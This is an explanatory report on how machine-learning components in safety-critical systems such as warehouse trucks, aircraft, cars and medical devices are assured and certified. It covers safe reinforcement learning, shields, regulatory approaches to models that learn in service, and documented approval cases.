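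*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) tested such methods on simulated robots that had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Cost, the measure of unsafe behaviour, was limited to 25 units per run of 1,000 steps. With the adjustable weight, the standard algorithm PPO exceeded this limit by only about 3% as much as ordinary PPO did, but it earned 24% as much reward. Another method, constrained policy optimisation, earned 78% as much reward as ordinary PPO but exceeded the limit by 59% as much. Newer algorithms may do better, but a supplier should report both reward and excess cost, since either figure alone can look impressive.

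The constraint also applies only to the average. If every step inside a hazard counts as one unit, a policy could avoid hazards completely in 39 runs, spend all 1,000 steps of the 40th inside one, and average 25 units per run. A certifier would want a limit on each run, or preferably on each action.

### Shields

A shield is a supervisor that checks each action against a simplified model of the surroundings. It can work during training as well as in service. Suppose a truck can move zero, one or two squares per step and change its speed by at most one square per step. It is moving at one square per step, with two free squares before a wall. If it speeds up, it will use both squares and then have to move at least one more, so the shield blocks the action, even though the truck wouldn't hit the wall until the following step. With three free squares, the shield would allow it.

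People are less predictable than walls. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare risks. Their shield allows action *a* in state *s* if

$$\Pr(\text{safe} \mid s, a) \ge \delta \, \max_{a'} \Pr(\text{safe} \mid s, a')$$

The probabilities cover a fixed number of future steps, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how close an action must come to the safest one available. The team tested the shield in the game Pac-Man, where the player has to avoid ghosts. In a small maze with one ghost, the learner won 4% of games without the shield and 84% with it. In a larger maze with two ghosts, the shield raised the win rate from 4% to 40%.

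These are large gains, but the learner still lost most games against two ghosts. This kind of shield doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety, because it always allows the least dangerous action, even when every action is dangerous. It also depends on a model of how the ghosts move, and a model of warehouse workers would be less reliable.

For the truck, a shield is most convincing when it enforces exact rules, such as permitted aisles and speeds. If engineers train the planner with the shield on, they should treat the shield as part of the product. The planner may never have learned to avoid the actions the shield blocked, so without the shield it could be more dangerous than a planner trained without one.

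### What Proposed Issue 03 requires

EASA's guidance on learning assurance originally focused on datasets. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 03 also covers training scenarios and knowledge bases. Applicants have to show that these are correct, complete and representative, and that the system can handle situations outside them. For a reinforcement-learning planner, simulator scenarios largely replace the dataset. The truck's engineers would therefore have to justify their choice of aisle layouts, floor conditions, crowd sizes and ways people step out from behind shelves.

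Proposed Issue 03 also adds two kinds of oversight for Level 3 systems: remote oversight, in which a person intervenes after an alert, and delegated oversight, in which an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the person watching. The truck would need delegated oversight wherever a person couldn't react in time, and the engineers would then have to provide assurance for the oversight system too.

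EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, so it aims to keep the uncertainty within known bounds. This is realistic but leaves a lot to negotiate. EASA says the paper is neither definitive nor detailed guidance, so an applicant can't assume that a particular number of scenarios, or a particular degree of match between simulator and reality, will be enough.

### Why a changed model needs new evidence

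Learning in service can make a model worse in conditions absent from its recent data. Suppose the truck uses a simple formula to predict its stopping distance and refits it after every stop. On a dry floor, the original formula gives 0.8 metres plus 0.3 metres per tonne, so a three-tonne load needs 1.7 metres. For a month, the truck carries only light loads. It stops in 0.8 metres when empty and in 0.9 metres with half a tonne, 5 cm less than the formula predicted, perhaps because of a measurement error. A new line fitted to these stops has a slope of only 0.2 metres per tonne, so it predicts 1.4 metres for three tonnes, which is 30 cm too short.

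Evidence that verifies the original formula doesn't apply to the new one, however thorough it is. In a neural network, a single training step can change every weight, so it is even harder to work out which earlier results still hold. Test hours from the old version don't carry over either. A fleet of 1,000 trucks must run for about four months without a failure to support a SIL 2 claim, so a model that changes every week never accumulates enough hours.

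If each truck learns separately, a fleet of 50 soon has 50 different models. The models may not all make the same mistake, which is an advantage, but each needs its own evidence.

### Three regulatory answers

| Approach | Example | Changes allowed without a new approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model | Early FAA approvals | None to the learned parameters | The model can fall behind as conditions change |
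| Approve a plan of changes | FDA rules for medical devices | Those in the plan, if they pass the agreed tests | The tests may miss a new fault |
| Single out "self-evolving" safety components | EU Machinery Regulation | Depends on what the manufacturer planned and the assessor examined | Its scope is unclear for frozen models |

TR 5469 also requires a frozen model at every usage level except D. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt, and that its first approvals will cover only learned AI. Engineers can still update a frozen detector by collecting new images, retraining it in the laboratory, verifying it and releasing it as a new version. This takes time, which can matter if the warehouse has just changed its uniforms.

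The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices shorten that delay with a predetermined change control plan. Congress provided for such plans in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on them for AI in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner.
2. A protocol that explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, including the results it must achieve.
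3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

A similar plan for the truck's detector could allow monthly retraining with images of new lamps and uniforms, provided that retraining didn't make the detector miss more people in any posture or light level. The engineers would need fresh test images as well as a fixed set, because repeatedly using the same images to choose between versions would weaken the evidence from those tests.

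This is the best of the three approaches for a detector that needs regular updates. It is less suitable for a truck that changes its own model after every stop, because the release tests would have to run automatically and nobody could review the results before the truck used the new model.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which takes effect on 20 January 2027, allows learning in service with added requirements. An independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Self-evolving control systems must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and their makers must ensure that safety-related decisions can be recorded and that the records are kept for a year. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* describes the treatment of self-evolving systems as central to the new machinery rules.

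"Self-evolving" most naturally describes a component that changes in use, but it could also cover a network that developed its behaviour during training. If it covers only components that change in use, a frozen person detector could be exempt from the mandatory independent assessment, even though it is just as opaque as one that keeps learning. If it also covers trained networks, it includes nearly all machine learning in safety functions and no longer singles out learning in service.

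### Machinery after the Digital Omnibus

The truck's makers also have to consider the EU's AI Act, which has its own requirements for high-risk AI. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. As a result, the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, although the rule for classifying a system as high-risk still does.

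The European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the protection as "relocated" rather than dropped. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.

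*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP (2026), explains that a manufacturer should no longer have to assess an AI safety component under the AI Act and then assess the whole machine again under the Machinery Regulation. Until machinery standards for AI are available, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the corresponding requirements.

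*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the German occupational-safety body KAN, describes the change as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time. Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the trade unions' objections in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and doesn't brake, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that the change leaves manufacturers without equivalent rules for AI until 2028, and that standards can't create a protection that the law doesn't contain.

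The point about standards is right, but moving machinery to Section B didn't cause most of the delay. The same Omnibus postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028, as KAN also reports, so machinery would have waited until then even if it had stayed in Section A. The main uncertainty is whether the Commission's version will be as strict. The example of the missing record is also fair for a frozen detector, which may not count as self-evolving.

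Ståhl and Romani also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The Omnibus definition doesn't, because it covers any component meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and any whose failure would endanger people. The truck's person detector qualifies on both grounds. The route planner probably qualifies on neither, as long as the brake and speed limits protect people on any route.

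Under the AI Act, the maker of a system that learns in service can describe future changes at the first assessment and then make them without a new assessment, much as under an FDA plan. This rule may not carry over to the Machinery Regulation, because it is not among those the Commission must reflect there. The regulation partly makes up for this by counting a change as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer hadn't foreseen or planned it. An explicit change plan would still give manufacturers and assessors more certainty.

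### Why general-purpose models are hard to certify

A truck maker could replace its person detector with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. The truck would send the model each camera image with a question such as "Is anyone in the aisle?" This would save a lot of development work but create four problems for a certifier.

A truck maker that uses a supplier's general-purpose model usually doesn't know what was in the training data. It therefore can't compare the data with the operational design domain, a step that EASA's learning assurance requires. It also can't be sure that its test images are new to the model, since the supplier may have collected them from the internet for training. Photographs from the truck maker's warehouse avoid that problem, as long as nobody has published them.

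A general-purpose model also has a much wider range of possible inputs and outputs than an ordinary detector. An ordinary detector may confuse a person with a shelf, but it won't react to the meaning of words on a jacket. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI put a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and the vision-language model CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with more than 99% confidence. A warehouse is full of printed labels, and a worker may be carrying one. Engineers can restrict the outputs to "yes" or "no", but they can't keep written words out of the camera's view.

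The way a prompt is written can change a language model's answer. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested prompts that differed only in format, such as spacing and punctuation. The accuracy of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters differed by up to 76 percentage points on the same task. Newer models may be much less sensitive, but the engineers would have to show that for their own task. They should treat the prompt as part of the software, keep its exact text fixed, and repeat the tests after any edit.

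Finally, a supplier can change a hosted model without the truck maker's knowledge. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. An update like this has the same effect on the evidence as learning in service, but the truck maker cannot control it. EASA lists sensitivity to model updates among the challenges of AI. This is the easiest of the four problems to solve, because the maker can download a model with open weights and keep a frozen copy.

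### General-purpose models in safety decisions

Specialised models can do better than language models on some narrow technical tasks. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of assessing the risk that objects in orbit will collide. A specialised model trained on unlabelled data scored highest, ahead of fully fine-tuned language models, and its results varied several times less between training runs. The researchers work for MSBAI, which developed the system, so they had an interest in this result.

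Their main argument doesn't depend on the scores. They want learned models to propose actions, a rules engine to check them, and validated physics to make the final decision. They think language models should not automate any decision with serious safety consequences, but can help people express what they want and review evidence. They reason that a model can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions, and that its confidence has the same blind spots as its predictions. This is a good reason not to use a language model as its own monitor, but a weaker reason to exclude language models in particular, since it applies equally to the truck's existing detector.

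Regulators are proposing limits on how much depends on such models:

- Proposed Issue 03 opens the way to off-the-shelf models, including language models, but only with strict limits on criticality and a careful evaluation of performance, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*.
- The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2024 assessment expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety, as Grosvenor and colleagues report.

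*Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) similarly recommends tests under changed conditions and a deterministic fallback. It also covers large pretrained models for satellite images.

### Does broad training help with rare situations?

The best argument for general-purpose models is that they have learned from far more varied data than a truck maker could collect. A detector trained only on warehouse images may never have been shown a person in a wheelchair or a carnival costume, while a model trained on much of the internet probably has. If rare situations cause most of the remaining accidents, a broadly trained model could be safer even if it is harder to certify.

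The photograph benchmarks support this, because CLIP and other models trained on large, varied datasets made the clearest gains on natural changes. Those results are several years old, but they concern the kind of shift that matters for the truck.

The 2026 orbital comparison shows that a specialised model can beat language models, but it is less useful for this question because it doesn't isolate rare situations. A model could do worse on average and still be better at detecting a worker in a costume. The opposite is also possible, because a large model may recognise costumes in general but miss people seen from a camera 30 cm above the floor.

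A direct test would compare a specialised detector and a general-purpose model that miss the same number of people in ordinary scenes, on unusual scenes absent from both training sets. The truck's engineers could stage such scenes with a worker lying beside a pallet, crouching behind a transparent panel or wearing a printed costume. They would need many different people and settings, and the number of independent scenes would still limit how low a failure rate they could demonstrate. Without such results, broad training is a good reason to start the detector from a pretrained network, but not to give it more authority.

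A vision-language model could already help during development by searching thousands of hours of recorded video for people who are kneeling or half hidden. Engineers could check the results and add them to the training data. EASA takes the view that a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. The engineers' check would cover the images the model finds, but not the ones it misses. If the search found nobody lying in the aisles and the engineers used that to argue that it never happens, they would need separate evidence of how often the model misses people.

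## What regulators and assessors have accepted so far

Few safety-critical systems with learned components have received full approval, and some of the best-documented attempts have run only in a simulator. A research demonstration can show that it is possible to write a safety argument, but not that an authority has accepted one.

### A runway sign reader designed for DAL C

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) designed a system that finds and reads airport signs in images from an aircraft's forward-facing camera. They considered three uses. If the system only tells pilots which signs it has found, it needs DAL D. If it warns the crew or brakes when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission, it needs DAL C. If it steers the aircraft around the airport by itself, it needs DAL B or A.

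They built the DAL C version with two neural networks and a monitor:

1. A YOLOv2 network, trained on images from the FlightGear simulator, draws a box around each sign and classifies it.
2. A Faster R-CNN network does the same job independently. A different person built it, in a different programming language, and trained it on images from another simulator, X-Plane.
3. The monitor compares the two answers. It passes on the first network's answer if both networks chose the same class and their boxes overlap enough. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid.

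The monitor measures overlap as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The threshold is 0.32, which two boxes of equal size reach when they share slightly less than half their area. The team chose this figure to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, but it doesn't show how far out of place a box can be before the aircraft is in danger.

With this architecture, each network has to meet only DAL D while the whole system claims DAL C. The team checked the design against 23 objectives that DAL C adds to DAL D. They met 14 directly. Another four concern the code on its final hardware, but the team tested only the trained models. For the last five, which include traceability and test coverage, they had no direct evidence and argued that the second network and the monitor compensate for its absence.

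That argument depends on the two networks rarely making the same mistake. Doran and Reif's digit readers shared many errors despite their different designs, so this assumption needs to be tested. Dmitriev and colleagues report how closely the boxes match, but not how often both networks are wrong on the same image. The monitor also can't help if both networks overlook a sign, because their answers then agree. This is probably the most dangerous failure for a system that should warn about holding positions.

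The data are also limited. One inventory in the paper covers 552 simulated images from three airports, 48 of them in snow. Its four weather labels account for only 480 images, so an assessor would ask about the other 72. An assessor would also want photographs of real signs.

Christensen and colleagues cite this work as a demonstration that machine learning can fit conventional assurance up to DAL C. It is a good example of how to organise the argument, but the team behind it did the compliance analysis itself, and no authority has approved the system.

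Another research project, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), set a target of one failure in 10,000 approaches for a DAL C runway detector. By the rule of three, showing this with tests alone would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. The designers make the task easier by training the network on every runway where it will be used. This is sensible when the list of runways is short and known, but the network still has to handle new weather, lighting and runway repairs.

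### The wait for a first aviation approval

EASA has been able to consider real products since April 2022, when it issued *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, a special condition for features that the ordinary rules don't cover. The best-known applicant is the Swiss company Daedalean, whose PilotEye system uses cameras and a neural network to find nearby aircraft, including gliders that don't transmit their position.

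PilotEye has several features that should make approval easier. According to AOPA, the aircraft owners' association, it backs up existing traffic-avoidance systems instead of replacing them. It also leaves decisions to the pilot. Daedalean told Scerri that it tests the algorithm on separate data and locks it before installation, so the algorithm doesn't change in flight. The target is design assurance level (DAL) C, and the FAA and EASA are working on the approval together.

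The expected approval date has moved repeatedly:

| Source | Expected approval |
|---|---|
| Hughes (2023), in *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* | 2023 |
| Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* | Early 2025 |
| AIN (2025), after two of four audits | End of 2025 |
| CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* | Early 2026 |

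EASA's AI programme manager gave the last date when speaking of a traffic detection system whose maker he did not name. He said continuous safety assessment would support the system once it was in service. In January 2026, Destinus (2026) announced that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs to develop AI for defence and civil aviation.

There is no good evidence that the traffic detector has been approved. Ryan's account of EASA's AI conference in September 2026 describes proposed rules and ten demonstration projects, but no approved AI system. It is safest to treat the detector as unapproved until EASA or the manufacturer announces otherwise. The locked model, backup role and in-service monitoring are therefore best described as parts of the plan rather than conditions of a certificate.

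In July 2026, EASA approved a system that warns of runway overruns for Embraer's E-Jet E2 aircraft, but the approval isn't evidence that EASA has accepted machine learning. The trade journal Le Journal de l'Aviation's report on the approval, *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié…* (2026), doesn't mention machine learning. It describes algorithms that calculate the landing distance from speed, weight, flaps, brakes and runway condition, which conventional software can do. The approval could be mistaken for the first certification of an AI system because Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected overrun warning systems to come before traffic detection.

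The FAA has made the most progress with a much smaller function, recommending a cruising altitude. Collins Aerospace built a compact neural network to do this job, which a slower conventional algorithm already did. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved a document that explains how this evidence can satisfy its requirements at DAL D.

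This agreement covers method and doesn't by itself show that an aircraft carries the network. It matters because an authority has agreed in writing what evidence it will accept for a neural network. Engineers can also use the existing algorithm to get a reference answer for any input they want to test, which the makers of a traffic detector can't do. In *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of Collins says the company deliberately started small and worked with the FAA for more than a year. The goal was to test the certification path, since the function itself was not new.

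### Pedestrian detection in cars and machines

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one of the few complete public safety cases for a learned component. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that helps drivers avoid pedestrians on country roads. When its radar detects an object in the car's path, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A separate out-of-distribution detector rejects images that don't resemble the training data.

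The safety case follows the AMLAS guidance and includes all 34 documents and other items the guidance specifies. The software is also public, so outsiders can check the argument against the system, which is rarely possible with a commercial product.

SMIRK doesn't brake when the out-of-distribution detector rejects an image. This suits a driver's aid because needless emergency braking could cause a crash and the driver can still brake. The same rule would be dangerous in the driverless warehouse truck, which should slow down when an image is unfamiliar. Its engineers therefore couldn't copy the SMIRK argument unchanged, even if they used the same network.

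SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers say nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. It shows that engineers can complete the AMLAS process for a narrow task, but not whether an approval authority would accept the result.

Ordinary cars provide better evidence of acceptance. Many use learned camera software, often together with radar, to recognise pedestrians and can brake automatically. Under UN Regulation No. 152, the approval tests include driving the finished car towards a pedestrian dummy that crosses its path at 5 km/h. The track tests are the same whatever technique the car uses, although the authority also reviews the manufacturer's safety documentation. The approval covers the whole braking system, assumes that the driver remains responsible, and doesn't give the learned software its own integrity level.

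Industrial machinery has no well-documented example of a certified product in which a learned person detector performs the safety function at a published performance level. Driverless trucks usually rely on safety-rated laser scanners for this function. Suppliers sell cameras that recognise people and warn forklift drivers, but these supplement the required protection and so need much less evidence than a detector that replaces it.

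### Driverless taxis and fleet data

Driverless taxis use learned software for far more than detecting people, and they have no driver to correct its mistakes. In the United States, federal regulators don't approve driving software before companies use it, though some states, including California, require permits. A driverless taxi on the road therefore hasn't necessarily passed anything like aviation certification.

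Operators combine a safety case with crash data. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), written with the driving-software company Wayve, describes how to organise a safety case for a system learned end to end. It divides the case into requirements, verification and operation after release, and requires engineers to record "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong. According to the paper, engineers can't rely on standards alone for such systems because suitable ones don't yet exist. The framework is a template, with no crash results to support it.

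Waymo has published the most crash data. Its researchers compare its crash rate per million miles, at each level of severity, with that of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. By September 2025, the fleet had driven 127 million miles, and Waymo reported about 90% fewer serious crashes.

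These differences are too large to dismiss. For injuries, they are much stronger evidence than any test on stored images, because they come from the complete vehicle in real traffic. But several limits affect how far the results extend:

- Waymo's own researchers did the comparison. They had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported, since companies must report minor crashes that two human drivers might settle between themselves.
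- The miles come from a few cities, mostly with good weather and on ordinary streets. They say little about snow or motorways.
- The software changed while the miles accumulated, so no single version has driven all of them.
- Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the average American rate, human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles.

A good average can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses, which is illegal since children may be crossing. Those incidents hardly affected the crash rate, but a safety engineer would want to fix the fault before it caused crashes.

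The other danger is that a fallback can do harm. In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Pulling over is usually safe after a crash, and average safety figures from earlier miles would not have revealed how dangerous it could be in this situation.

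### How medical devices gain approval

Medicine has accepted far more learned systems than aviation. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had passed 1,200 entries by mid-2025, most of them for reading medical images. The evidence behind them varies a lot, because manufacturers can use three main routes:

| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to it |
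| De Novo classification | The device is new, with low to moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, with suitable controls |
| Premarket approval | The device has the highest level of risk | The same assurance, normally with clinical evidence |

Most AI devices on the FDA's list used the 510(k) route. The FDA can clear a device this way based on a comparison with an older product, without a trial of whether patients do better. The length of the list is therefore weak evidence that learned models in general are safe.

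IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised through its De Novo route in 2018, is more informative because it works without a specialist. It examines photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes and outputs a recommendation either to refer the patient or to test again in a year. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018). The system detected 87.2% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

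The FDA allowed a system built on neural networks to make a diagnosis on its own, although it missed about one case in eight. That error rate would be far too high for an aircraft control system. But the disease usually develops slowly, the next test may catch a missed case, and many of these patients would otherwise have had no eye examination.

The Swedish mammography trial tested whether radiologists do better with AI than without it. About 106,000 women were randomly assigned to two groups. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score, and one radiologist read the low-risk examinations while two read the high-risk ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination.

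In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (January 2026), Gommers and colleagues report that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not cause more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer.

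Random assignment makes this better evidence than the taxi comparison, because the two groups of women should differ only in how their images were read. The trial tested the software, reading rules and radiologists together, so its result wouldn't cover a hospital that used the same network to dismiss low-risk images with no radiologist. It also wouldn't fully cover a hospital with much less experienced radiologists.

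### What explains acceptance

| System | Authority | Other protection | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins altitude adviser | Advises a pilot | Pilot | Training records and tests | FAA agreed the method, at DAL D |
| PilotEye | Alerts a pilot | Pilot, other traffic systems | Audits and tests | No confirmed approval, aimed at DAL C |
| Runway Sign Classifier | Warns or brakes | Second network, monitor | Simulated images | Research |
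| SMIRK | Brakes | Driver, radar | Simulated driving | Research |
| Waymo taxis | Drives alone | Several types of sensor, remote staff | Safety case and fleet data | In service under state rules |
| IDx-DR | Diagnoses alone | Repeat tests, referral | Clinical trial | FDA authorised |
| Mammography software | Advises radiologists | Radiologists | Randomised trial | In clinical use |

Technique family explains little about which systems authorities have accepted, since every system in the table uses neural networks, including those still waiting. How the model learns seems to matter more. These systems rely mainly on training before release, and none changes its own model during use.

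The aviation systems' limited authority explains their acceptance well. The FAA started with advice that a pilot can ignore, and the traffic detector has only slightly more authority. Limited authority doesn't explain the acceptance of IDx-DR or the taxis, which act alone. Their makers instead had results from actual use or a clinical trial, which they could compare with a human standard or a target agreed in advance.

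That route is available only where engineers can measure failures in a reasonable time. They can test an 85% detection target in a trial of 900 patients, or measure injuries across a large taxi fleet. Neither method could demonstrate the failure rates allowed at DAL A or SIL 4, and none of the examples is a precedent for approving a learned component at those levels without a proof or a conventional fallback.

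Nearly every case includes surrounding checks, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed to acceptance. Regulators may have accepted the Collins network because a pilot reviews its advice, because a wrong altitude does little harm, or because the function was easy to test. All three are true of it. Separating their effects would require similar products that differed in only one of these respects, and there are far too few approvals for that.

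The examples also aren't a fair sample. Collins deliberately chose an easy function. Researchers tend to publish the safety cases they finish, and companies seldom announce withdrawn applications. Operators with poor crash records may lose their permits before they drive enough miles for a study. The approved systems therefore probably make certification look easier than it is for a typical applicant.

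The table has the opposite bias for simple models, because an authority may approve a short formula or a small decision tree as conventional software once engineers have checked it, and nobody then adds it to a list of AI products. The learned models that are easiest to certify may therefore be missing from the table, so the absence of decision trees is not evidence against the truck's braking tree.
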